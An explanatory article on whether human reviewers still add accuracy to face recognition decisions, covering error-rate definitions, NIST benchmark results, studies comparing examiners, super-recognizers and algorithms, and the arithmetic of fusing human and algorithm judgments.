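# Does human review still add accuracy once face recognition algorithms outperform people?

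## What does a human reviewer of a face match do, and how is accuracy measured?

Face recognition software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, airlines to board passengers, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and police forces to identify unknown faces in crime-scene photographs. With pictures of strangers, the best algorithms now make fewer mistakes than most people do. Many laws and police policies still require a human reviewer to accept or reject the algorithm's result before anybody acts on it. Police in the UK run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs (pictures taken of people detained at police stations). Under the rules in the UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, every result counts as intelligence, not evidence.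 Officers must compare the faces by eye and look for corroboration, meaning evidence of identity that does not come from comparing the same two faces.

Whether reviewers make the outcome more accurate depends on what they may do with the algorithm's result, and on how one counts mistakes.

### From two images to a decision

The software first finds and aligns the face in each image. A neural network then converts each face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar across different photographs of the same person. A second, usually much simpler program compares the two templates and gives a similarity score, which is higher when the images look more like the same person. If the score reaches the threshold, the system declares a match. The system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, as Grother explained in *Face Recognition* (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards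 and Technology (NIST), which benchmarks these algorithms.

Developers choose their own scales for match scores, so a score should not be read as the probability of a match. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. Grother gives an example with two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match them, because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high with that algorithm.

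Verification means comparing one image with another to check a claimed identity. An e-gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph on the passport chip. Identification means searching for one person's image in a gallery of many enrolled people.

Identification is harder, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the threshold lets through one in a million pairs of different people. At an e-gate, an impostor then has a one-in-a-million chance. A search of 180,000 photographs makes 180,000 comparisons, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^180,000, or about 16%. So a search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one check to give the same security, as Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, point out. (Some search algorithms hold their false alarms steadier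 than this, according to Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, so the sum is only a guide.)

A face search can be set up to return only the gallery images that reach a threshold score. Such a thresholded search often returns nothing. Live police cameras in the UK work this way. Some ignore scores below 0.6, and Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* gives the officially recommended threshold as 0.64. NIST considers thresholded searches right for uses such as aircraft boarding, where false alarms must be rare and staff seldom step in.

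Police investigations usually use a search with no threshold. Much like a web search engine, it ranks gallery images by similarity score and always returns a fixed number of the top results, called the candidate list. If the person in the search image is not in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100%. In practice, a search with a threshold can work similarly if the operator can lower the threshold. In a procedure that Grother attributes to Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, an operator who gets no results at a threshold of 45 may lower it to 42 and get two leads.

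### Counting the errors

Every face comparison involves either a mated pair (two images of the same person) or a non-mated pair (images of two different people), and each kind allows one mistake. NIST's definitions give four rates, two for each task:

- The false match rate (FMR), for verification, is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR), also for verification, is the share of mated pairs that score below it.
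- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that return anybody at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold.

The harm from each error depends on the setting. If an e-gate fails to match a genuine traveller, that traveller has to try again or go to the staffed desk. If a crime-scene search misses the culprit, the error helps the culprit and harms everyone else. If the search returns the wrong person, it harms someone whose photograph happened to be in the gallery.

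Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Two tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, show this. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm that UK police were using, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the one chosen for a new Home Office service. Both tests used photographs of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The counts marked "about" come from the published percentages.

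| Algorithm and threshold | Right person not returned in first place (3,513 mated searches) | Somebody wrong returned (3,914 non-mated searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, no threshold | 3 | 3,914 |
| Cognitec, 0.9 | about 285 | 0 |
| Idemia, 2010 | 0 | about 196 |
| Idemia, 3500 | 0 | 0 |
| Idemia, 7727 | about 176 | 0 |

With Cognitec's algorithm, the laboratory could accept a false alarm on every non-mated search, miss about one true match in twelve, or choose a threshold between those extremes. Idemia's algorithm separated mated from non-mated searches completely, and only thresholds outside the range 3052 to 3981 produced false alarms or missed matches.

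But that result comes from an easy test. The volunteers were mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets, and the photographs were generally good. The laboratory notes that poorer images shift the scores and may call for a different threshold. By the usual statistical bound, zero false alarms in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 1,300, and the rate could be even higher because the searches involved only 401 people. A gallery of 19 million would also give about a hundred times as many opportunities for a chance resemblance.

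UK police chiefs faced this trade-off in 2024. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they learned that September that their search system more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads. DESIblitz, citing The Guardian, reports that the share of searches with a potential match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Judging either decision would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which those figures don't show.

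### Measuring how well a judge tells faces apart

Human reviewers have thresholds too. A reviewer who says "same person" only when nearly sure will make fewer false matches but more false non-matches than an equally skilled reviewer who requires less certainty. Comparing their skill therefore requires both error rates.

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, to separate a judge's skill from their caution. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the judge some impression of likeness. The impressions from mated pairs form one bell curve, and those from non-mated pairs form another that overlaps it but is centred lower on the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the point above which the judge says "same", measured from midway between the curves. A positive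 c means that the judge leans towards "different".

Both come from two observed proportions. Let H be the share of mated pairs that the judge calls "same", and F the share of non-mated pairs that the judge calls "same". Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1).

Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 801 people without training in face comparison, who did not know what any algorithm had decided. The volunteers answered "same" to 67% of the mated pairs and to 8.5% of the non-mated pairs in the easiest of three groups. Φ⁻¹(0.67) is 0.44 and Φ⁻¹(0.085) is −1.37, so d′ is 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81 and c is about 0.47 (the paper has 0.46 because of rounding). The volunteers leaned towards "different", possibly in part because each person saw nine non-mated pairs and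 only three mated ones. With the same d′ and no lean, they would have accepted about 82% of the mated pairs and 18% of the non-mated ones, about twice as many false matches as before.

The other common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots H against F for every possible threshold. AUC is also the chance that a judge rates a random mated pair as more alike than a random non-mated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used a test with 42 mated and 42 non-mated pairs, which people rated on a five-point scale from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are different". There are 1,764 ways to match a mated pair with a non-mated pair, and AUC is the share in which the mated pair was rated more alike, with ties counted as half. AUC is calculated the same way from an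 algorithm's similarity scores, so people and algorithms can be compared on one scale. If the two bell curves have equal widths, AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), so a d′ of 1.81 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90.

A weakness of AUC is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that no border agency would use. NIST tracks the progress of algorithms by their false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million, but a test with 42 non-mated pairs cannot measure a false match rate much below one in 42. A person and an algorithm could therefore have similar AUCs on a short test but perform very differently at the thresholds agencies choose. Advertised accuracy figures also depend on the test settings. Grother, Ngan and Watson would respond to a claim like "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" by asking how large the gallery was, at what false accept rate the figure holds, and whether a hit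 had to come first in the list.

### What "human review" can mean

The phrase covers at least four arrangements, and they give the person quite different powers.

Police give the reviewer a veto, so a match counts only if the reviewer also accepts it. The reviewer sees only what the algorithm has passed on, so they can reject false matches (and, by mistake, true ones) but cannot recover a match the algorithm missed. In UK police searches, more than one officer typically examines the candidates, according to the National Physical Laboratory.

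A reviewer has more to do when the algorithm returns a list of candidates, because they must choose one face or none. The laboratory's tests assume a list of up to six faces when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches from a phone, and up to 200 for searches after the event. Because the algorithm always returns candidates, only the reviewer's judgment can prevent a false match when the person isn't in the database. Grother therefore treats the system as the algorithm plus the human, and lists some of the factors that affect the human's performance: the time allowed, training, aptitude, fatigue, the display, and whatever else the officer knows about the case.

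Airport e-gates often let matched travellers through without human review and send those they refuse to an officer. The officer can correct a false non-match by admitting a genuine traveller, but can also mistakenly admit an impostor whom the gate rightly stopped. The officer has no chance to catch an impostor whom the gate accepted. Uber has described a similar safeguard for food couriers, who must take a selfie that software compares with their profile picture. In a statement that Grother and colleagues reproduce, a spokesperson said that "robust human review" backed decisions about people's livelihoods.

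Under free choice, the reviewer sees the algorithm's answer, either a score or the word "match", and can then decide either way. Phillips and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies of this kind, in which participants knew roughly how accurate the algorithm was and sometimes overrode it when it was right.

Fusion takes the final decision away from both. The person rates the pair without seeing the algorithm's answer, and a formula combines the rating with the score. Phillips and colleagues used about the simplest formula there is. They stretched the algorithm's output to fit the range of the human ratings,

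ŝ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

and then took the average of ŝ and the person's rating. Here s is the algorithm's output for the pair, and h_min and h_max are the ends of the human range. Their s was a distance between templates, so a high value meant *less* alike, in line with a rating scale on which 5 meant "sure they are different". Say the distance lies eight-tenths of the way along the algorithm's range. On a scale of 1 to 5 it becomes 4.2. If the reviewer gave the pair a 2, leaning towards "same", the fused rating is 3.1, a shade on the "different" side of the middle. The reviewer's confidence counts, which it cannot do in a yes-or-no veto, and so does the algorithm's.

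### When review adds accuracy

Suppose a reviewer working alone has an AUC of 0.85, the algorithm alone has 0.95, and the two together reach 0.92. The algorithm has made the reviewer much more accurate, but the agency would have been more accurate still using the algorithm alone.

The two comparisons give different results in practice, for other tasks as well as for faces. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of experiments on people working with many kinds of AI, pooled results for both. Across 1,955 results, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The results varied enormously from task to task, so the average is a poor forecast for face matching. But an experiment that doesn't test the algorithm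 alone cannot show that the reviewer adds accuracy to it, however much the algorithm improves the reviewer's performance.

Review adds accuracy only if it produces a team gain, meaning the person and algorithm together beat the better of the two alone. Phillips and colleagues measure this gain as the AUC of the fused pair minus the AUC of the better partner. When the algorithm is the better partner, the team has to beat the algorithm.

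When the comparison uses error rates instead of AUC, the algorithm alone should also be set to the threshold that gives it the same false match rate as the team. A reviewer who can only reject the algorithm's matches will almost always reduce false matches, but so would a higher threshold without a reviewer. If the team then misses fewer mated pairs, the reviewer has added accuracy.

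## Are the best algorithms more accurate than people?

With good photographs of strangers, the best algorithms overtook ordinary people in about 2007 and are now far more accurate. It is less certain that they also beat the most skilled people, because the best-known test of specialists used only 20 pairs of faces and algorithms that are now at least nine years old.

### Students, examiners and super-recognizers

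O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, in *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (2007), compared seven algorithms with students at the University of Texas at Dallas. One photograph in each pair was taken under controlled lighting, as for a passport, and the other in an uncontrolled setting such as a corridor. An older algorithm sorted the pairs into easy and difficult ones. In the main experiment, 49 students saw 240 pairs for two seconds each and rated how likely it was that both showed the same person. Three of the seven algorithms beat the students on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones.

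These algorithms were weak by today's standards. In the competition they came from, the median algorithm recognised only 42% of pairs showing the same person under this kind of lighting, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in a thousand pairs showing different people. So the result reflects how badly people match strangers as much as how good the software was. Students did no better with unlimited time than with two seconds, and accuracy fell only when the pictures disappeared after half a second.

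Professionals at work did not do much better than the students, who had only two seconds. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes research from 2010 in which an algorithm was more accurate than thousands of customs inspectors on straightforward comparisons.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, set a much higher bar by testing people who are skilled at comparing faces. Forensic facial examiners compare faces slowly and in detail, and may testify in court. Facial reviewers are trained to make quicker comparisons that give investigators leads, though in this study they did not see an algorithm's result. Super-recognizers have no training but are naturally very good with faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as controls.

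The test had 12 pairs showing the same person and 8 showing different people, all difficult. The researchers started with pairs that the leading algorithms of 2006 had done poorly or failed on, then narrowed them down based on mistakes students and examiners had made in earlier experiments. Everyone except the students had three months to finish and could use software tools. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from strong support for "same person" to strong support for "different people". Four neural networks, built between 2015 and 2017, scored the same pairs.

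| Judge | Number tested | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Better 2017 algorithm | 1 | 0.96 |
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Other 2017 algorithm | 1 | 0.85 |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| 2016 algorithm | 1 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | 1 | 0.68 |

In two years, the algorithms improved from the accuracy of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. But individual accuracy varied widely within the groups. Each of the three specialist groups included somebody less accurate than the median student, and every group except the students included somebody with a perfect score. The best algorithm was more accurate than 73% of the specialists but less accurate than 35% of the examiners.

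I would not read much into the small differences at the top of the table. The test had 12 mated and 8 non-mated pairs, so there are 96 comparisons between a mated and a non-mated pair. An AUC of 0.96 means the algorithm ranked about 92 of them correctly, against about 89 for the median examiner. A judge who rated a single non-mated pair above all the mated ones would get 12 of the 96 comparisons wrong, which lowers the AUC by 0.125. That is more than the gap between the median examiner and the median super-recognizer. Phillips and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three specialist groups.

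AUC also ignores how people use the confidence scale, and on this examiners did better than their median AUC suggests. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9% of pairs showing different people, while students gave it much more often. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners use the whole scale, while super-recognizers' ratings cluster at the confident end. Examiners' intermediate ratings therefore carry usable information, which may partly explain why averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores was more accurate than either alone.

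Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, ran the same 20 pairs through the algorithms that developers had sent to NIST by then. Some algorithms scored every pair showing the same person higher than every pair showing different people, which is an AUC of 1. They warned that with only 20 pairs, the results could change a lot on a larger or different set.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that the average person gets 20% to 30% of face comparisons wrong, and that many professional groups, including passport officers, do about as badly. People have a similar error rate on the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, which psychologists use to measure this skill. They average about 76%, or 61 of 80 pairs, while one neural network got 78 right.

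### How accurate are algorithms in 2026?

NIST tests verification continuously, and its summary now lists 451 developers. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a review of NIST's results as of October 19 by Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition software. They are false non-match rates, so lower is better. The best figure in each row can belong to a different developer.

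| Photographs compared | False match rate allowed | Best, March 2023 | Best, October 2026 | Median developer, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border photo, heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
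| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.94% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

An officer takes the border photographs with a webcam. The kiosk photographs come from machines that nobody supervises, so many travellers are looking down at the screen and some faces are partly out of the frame. (Neurotechnology describes the kiosk comparison a little differently in the two years, so that row is only a rough guide to progress.)

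When comparing two mugshots, the best algorithm misses one in 500 pairs that show the same person and falsely matches one in 100,000 pairs that show different people. The 20% to 30% error rate for people is at least a hundred times the algorithm's miss rate, but this comparison is unfair to people because psychologists deliberately pick hard pairs, while NIST pairs strangers more or less at random, at most making sure that they are of the same sex.

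But the best algorithms are clearly more accurate than untrained people on photographs like these. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study made both kinds of error far more often, so the algorithms are better whatever threshold one prefers.

On border photographs, the median developer's algorithm misses about 17 times as many mated pairs as the leader's. The algorithm ranked 112th on that test in the March 2026 results missed 1.08% of pairs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. An agency that bought its software some years ago, or bought it cheaply, doesn't get the accuracy of the best algorithms, so its reviewers have more errors to catch.

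Accuracy in searches is harder to determine, partly because people quote the figures carelessly. Kim and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.13% for matching visa photographs with border photographs in a gallery of 12.4 million, but that gallery and those photographs come from different tests. In NIST's results for March 2023, as Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists them, the gallery of 12 million held mugshots, and the visa and border test used 1.6 million photographs. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* also describes the 12 million as mugshots. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* still gives 1.6 million for border photographs in August 2025.

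The 0.13% figure is about right for both tests. When false alarms were allowed on 0.3% of searches for people not in the database, the best algorithm in March 2023 missed 0.12% of the people it should have found among 12 million mugshots, and 0.16% in the visa and border test. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC had a 0.15% miss rate in 2024, with false alarms on only 0.1% of searches.

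IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest algorithm came first on the 12 million mugshots and made over 40% fewer errors in the visa and border search than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gave no absolute error rates.

Searches still separate good algorithms from very good ones because they allow far fewer false matches per comparison. If comparisons were independent, a false alarm on 0.3% of searches among 1.6 million people would correspond to roughly two false matches per billion comparisons. The verification tests above allow between 1,000 and 10,000 per billion.

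### Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels

The table shows that progress on mugshots has stopped. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, found the same when he compared the ten best algorithms less than three years old with the ten best older ones. Error rates had fallen about 1.5-fold on visa and border photographs and more than threefold on faces turned by over 45°, but hardly at all on mugshots.

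Klare, who spoke for the software vendor ROC, suspected that some of the remaining errors aren't caused by flaws in the algorithms. They could come from identical twins, unusable images, unrelated lookalikes, or mislabeled pairs. Klare asked whether the algorithms or the humans are wrong when all ten leading algorithms give the same "wrong" answer on the same pair.

Photographs are easily mislabeled. If a clerk files photographs of two different men under one name, the benchmark treats them as a mated pair and counts an algorithm's correct rejection as a false non-match. When the best algorithm misses two mated pairs in 1,000, one such label per 1,000 would account for half of its errors. If one man has records under two names, the benchmark treats his photographs as a non-mated pair with a very high score. Enough of these pairs would raise the threshold and make the algorithms miss more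 genuine matches.

Some of the errors counted against algorithms appear to have come from flawed test data. In 2019 NIST replaced its mugshot collection with one that had much more reliable identity labels, and Grother and colleagues reported substantially lower false non-match rates. They also corrected some labels in a collection of news-style photographs. Two years later NIST (2021) dealt with test images that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as faces on tattoos, T-shirts and pictures on a wall, and miss rates fell for every algorithm.

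It is unclear how much of today's 0.20% error rate is label error. Klare, a vendor with an obvious interest in the answer, raised the question but gave no count. In a 2019 report on searches, NIST attributed the remaining errors largely to ageing over many years, facial injury and poor images, which are real failures rather than label errors. I suspect both kinds are present, since the labels have already turned out to be wrong once. A difference of two hundredths of a percentage point between two leading algorithms on mugshots therefore means very little, and the true gap between algorithms and people on good photographs is, if anything, slightly larger than the measured one.

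### What the benchmarks leave out

Mugshots and visa photographs are among the easiest face images to match. Police often start from a frame of security video or a picture from a stranger's phone, and algorithms do much worse on such images. The hardest collection in Grother and colleagues' 2019 tests came from investigations of child abuse, where faces appear at any angle, are sometimes partly hidden by hair or hands, and vary widely in resolution. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1 in 100 pairs of different people, the best algorithm missed 30% of the pairs that showed the same person. In a simulated search of the same material, the best algorithms ranked the right child first 72% of the time.

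Those figures are seven years old, and Klare thinks that errors on such uncontrolled images are still falling exponentially. But he also complained that NIST's continuing benchmarks have no test set for them, so there are the fewest current measurements for the images where a reviewer might matter most. Profile mugshots are somewhat easier than these images, but the angle still causes many more errors than a frontal view. When NIST searched 1.6 million mugshots for people photographed in profile, the best algorithm of March 2023 failed to put the right person first in 5.17% of searches, against 0.08% for frontal mugshots.

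An algorithm can also rank the right person first but with a score too low to confirm the match. In 2019, according to NIST, at least 5% of images gave scores too low to tell true matches from false ones, even though the right person often came first. In such cases, NIST wrote, "human adjudication becomes necessary". This problem has since nearly disappeared for the leading algorithms with good portraits. In 2023, the best one found 99.88% of people among the 12 million mugshots while staying within the limit on false alarms. The problem is presumably still common with poor images.

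An average also hides differences between groups. False match rates in the 2019 mugshot and visa tests varied with the ethnicity, age and sex of the two people compared, so a single threshold protects some groups from false matches better than others. IDEMIA Public Security says its 2026 algorithm is in the top tier for fairness in false alarms, but it again published no figures in the announcement.

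Human judges have a similar problem. Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023) describes the "other-race effect", by which people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they seldom meet. White super-recognizers with little experience of Black faces recognize them better than the average person does, but less well than they recognize white faces. O'Toole and colleagues used only white faces, and Phillips and colleagues listed testing a wider range of demographic groups as future work. Neither comparison shows whether an agency's reviewers would reduce the differences in accuracy between groups or add to them.

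The answer also depends on which people the algorithms are compared with. Forensic examiners usually take days or weeks over a comparison, and Phillips and colleagues treated an earlier test that allowed 30 seconds per pair as a lower bound on what examiners can do. The finding that students gain nothing from extra time probably doesn't apply to people who have a method for using it. But a police force with thousands of searches a month cannot have an examiner spend a week on each one. For most face searches, the human accuracy that matters is that of an officer with a few minutes, which the 2018 study did not measure.

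NIST's evaluation will not settle how examiners compare with current software, because *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) places human accuracy in forensic work outside its scope. The examiners tested in 2018 were compared only with algorithms from 2017 or earlier. Repeating that test with the same 20 image pairs would no longer be informative, because nobody can outscore an algorithm that gets every pair right. A fair comparison would need pairs that are hard for the algorithms of 2026, but such pairs are rare among good photographs, and some would turn out to be mislabeled.

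According to the headline of the Nautilus article, super-recognizers still see faces better than AI. This comes from an interview with James Dunn, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales who studies super-recognizers, but his claim was narrower. He said AI does very well with controlled, high-quality images, such as those taken at an e-gate, but super-recognizers are more accurate at finding one person in a low-resolution picture of a crowd, such as security camera footage. The article names no study that measured this.

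The existing measurements don't support the headline. In the 2018 test of 20 frontal photograph pairs, the median super-recognizer was well behind the best algorithm, and only 3 of the 13 beat it. *Selecting police super-recognisers* tested police super-recognisers on hard pairs, using face recognition software to pick the look-alikes, but its benchmarks were students and forensic examiners. Dunn may well have been right about blurred video in June 2023, since the algorithms were weakest there. Finding out whether that is still true would take a test of super-recognizers and a 2026 algorithm on the same blurred pairs.

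## Can a less accurate person still improve the result?

A person who makes more mistakes than the algorithm can still improve the result, as long as they make those mistakes on different pairs of photographs. Suppose an algorithm gives a middling score to two photographs of the same woman because she has turned her head in one of them. A reviewer who is less accurate overall may still notice the same small scar in both. The review would not help if the turned head confused the reviewer too.

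How different the mistakes have to be depends on how far the person lags behind, and signal detection theory gives the exact relation.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Let A be the algorithm's sensitivity (d′), H the human's, and r the correlation between their errors, calculated separately for mated and non-mated pairs. If r is 0, two strangers who look alike to the algorithm are no more likely than other strangers to look alike to the human. If r is 1, the same pairs mislead both to the same degree.

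Now put both judges' impressions on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and add them up with a weight for each judge. The best possible weights give the team a sensitivity of

d′² = (A² + H² − 2rAH) / (1 − r²)

and equal weights, which amount to a plain average, give

d′ = (A + H) / √(2(1 + r))

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) uses the best-weights formula, in slightly different notation, to predict when a person and an image classifier will do well together.

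An algorithm with A = 4, working alone, misses 18% of mated pairs when its threshold is set to falsely match one non-mated pair in 1,000. The table shows the results of adding a person with H = 2 at the same false match rate.

| Error correlation r | d′ with best weights | Mated pairs missed | d′ with plain average | Mated pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 8% | 4.24 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 4.13 | 15% | 3.79 | 24% |
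| 0.5 | 4.00 | 18% | 3.46 | 35% |

Combining the algorithm's judgments with those of a person half as sensitive cuts misses by more than half compared with the algorithm alone, if their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding the same person's judgments doesn't help even with the best weights, and simply averaging the two nearly doubles the misses.

The reason is easier to see if one rearranges the best-weights formula:

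d′² = A² + (H − rA)² / (1 − r²)

Among pairs that the algorithm gives the same score, the person still rates mated pairs higher than non-mated pairs by an average of H − rA. This difference is the only information the person adds to the score. It disappears when the correlation r equals H/A, which is 0.5 in the example. A person with a quarter of the algorithm's sensitivity adds nothing at a correlation of 0.25. So as algorithms improve, the reviewer's errors must be less and less correlated with the algorithm's for review to improve accuracy.

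The formula shows a gain again once r rises above H/A, and at r = 0.8 the team is back to 4.47. But the best weight for the person is then negative, so a "same" from the person lowers the score. In effect, the person's answer becomes a measure of whatever misleads both judges, such as bad lighting. Steyvers and colleagues found the same turning point. A police force would have trouble explaining to a court why an officer's "same person" counted against a match, so in practice an r above H/A brings no gain.

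With plain averaging, a much less accurate person makes the result worse. Even if the person's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, the person needs at least √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the algorithm's sensitivity for the average to be as good as the algorithm alone. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the person needs 73%. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes the same 41% limit for two people. In an earlier experiment by the same group, two observers each judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with higher contrast, then talked through their disagreements. Pairs of similar ability beat their better member. When one partner was much weaker, the pair did not, and its results fitted the equal-weights formula. The researchers' explanation is that people share how confident they feel but not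 how reliable that confidence is, so a poor observer's certainty sounds just like a good observer's. A computer can avoid this problem if someone has measured both judges' accuracy beforehand.

These formulas assume bell-shaped noise of the same size for both kinds of pair, and a simple weighted sum. Jones (2016) calls these assumptions open to question in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*. Face systems run at thresholds that let through at most one non-mated pair in 100,000. Errors at those thresholds come from the far tails of the curves, where small departures from a bell shape matter most. The formulas are therefore a better guide to whether a person helps than to how much.

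### Averaging people with algorithms

In their 2018 study, Phillips and colleagues averaged judgments on the 20 difficult pairs. One examiner averaged with the better 2017 algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0, against 0.93 for the median examiner and 0.96 for the algorithm alone. So at least half of the examiners, when combined with the algorithm, ranked every pair correctly. Adding the other 2017 algorithm brought no further gain. Two examiners averaged with each other did significantly worse than one examiner with the better algorithm. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners to reach a median of 1.0, and ten students together reached only 0.88.

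The older algorithms in the study were weaker than the examiners. The 2016 algorithm, with an AUC of 0.76, helped an examiner about as much as a second examiner did, while the 2015 algorithm, at 0.68, did not help. Converted to d′, the 2016 algorithm had about 48% of the median examiner's sensitivity and the 2015 algorithm about 32%. The 41% limit for plain averaging with unrelated errors falls between them, so the formula correctly predicts both results, though two data points are only a rough check.

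*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* repeated the exercise on another 20 pairs from a 2018 proficiency test for forensic laboratories. Ten open-source networks averaged an AUC of 0.88, and 16 examiners averaged 0.91. Teams that mixed people and networks reached between 0.92 and 0.99 and almost always beat teams of only people or only networks. The published figures use the networks that did best on this same test, which inflates them slightly, but the results were similar for almost all ten.

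In both studies, the most accurate teams combined judges of nearly equal skill. But a police officer or border guard who reviews a modern algorithm's matches is usually much less accurate than the algorithm, so we need to know how large the gap can be before human review stops improving the result.

### The proximal accuracy rule

Phillips and colleagues began their 2025 study with research on more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by 140 doctors. Pooling the doctors' opinions beat the best doctor in a group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. Phillips and colleagues called this the proximal accuracy rule, under which two judgments should be combined only if the judges' accuracies are close. They then tested whether the rule holds between a person and a face recognition algorithm.

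Their main test used the 84 pairs described earlier. The 73 participants were 27 forensic examiners, 32 students, and 14 untrained people attending a meeting of facial identification specialists. Each participant had 30 seconds per pair. The machine was a network published in 2015, with an AUC of 0.947. The researchers averaged each participant's judgments with the machine's and calculated the team gain.

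Many people who were less accurate than the machine still improved on its result when teamed with it, but once the accuracy gap was large enough, the machine did better alone. Everybody who was more accurate than the machine gained from teaming with it. The gain shrank as the gap in AUC between person and machine widened (correlation −0.90). Of the 73 teams, 18 (24.66%) did worse than the machine alone, and the worst team had an AUC of 0.874.

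The researchers then tried what they call intelligent fusion, a selective rule with a limit, λ:

- if the person's AUC and the machine's differ by λ or less, average their judgments;
- otherwise, use the machine's judgment alone.

They calculated the whole group's average AUC at a range of limits and kept the one that gave the highest average. They repeated the analysis with the 184 people and 20 pairs from the 2018 study, using the better 2017 algorithm.

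| | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone (AUC) | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everybody averaged with the machine (mean AUC) | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Selective fusion (mean AUC) | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Largest useful gap, λ | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest human AUC that still helped | 0.855 | 0.770 |

On the 84 pairs, the machine alone made errors on about 93 of the 1,764 comparisons used to compute the AUC. Averaging everybody in reduced the errors to about 67, and selective fusion reduced them to about 55.

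On the 20 pairs, including everybody in the average gave a worse result than the machine alone, 0.944 against 0.958. The median team beat the machine, at 0.969, but the weakest participants pulled the mean down. This group included students, and fingerprint examiners with no training in faces. An agency that requires all its staff to review matches is closer to this arrangement than to selective fusion.

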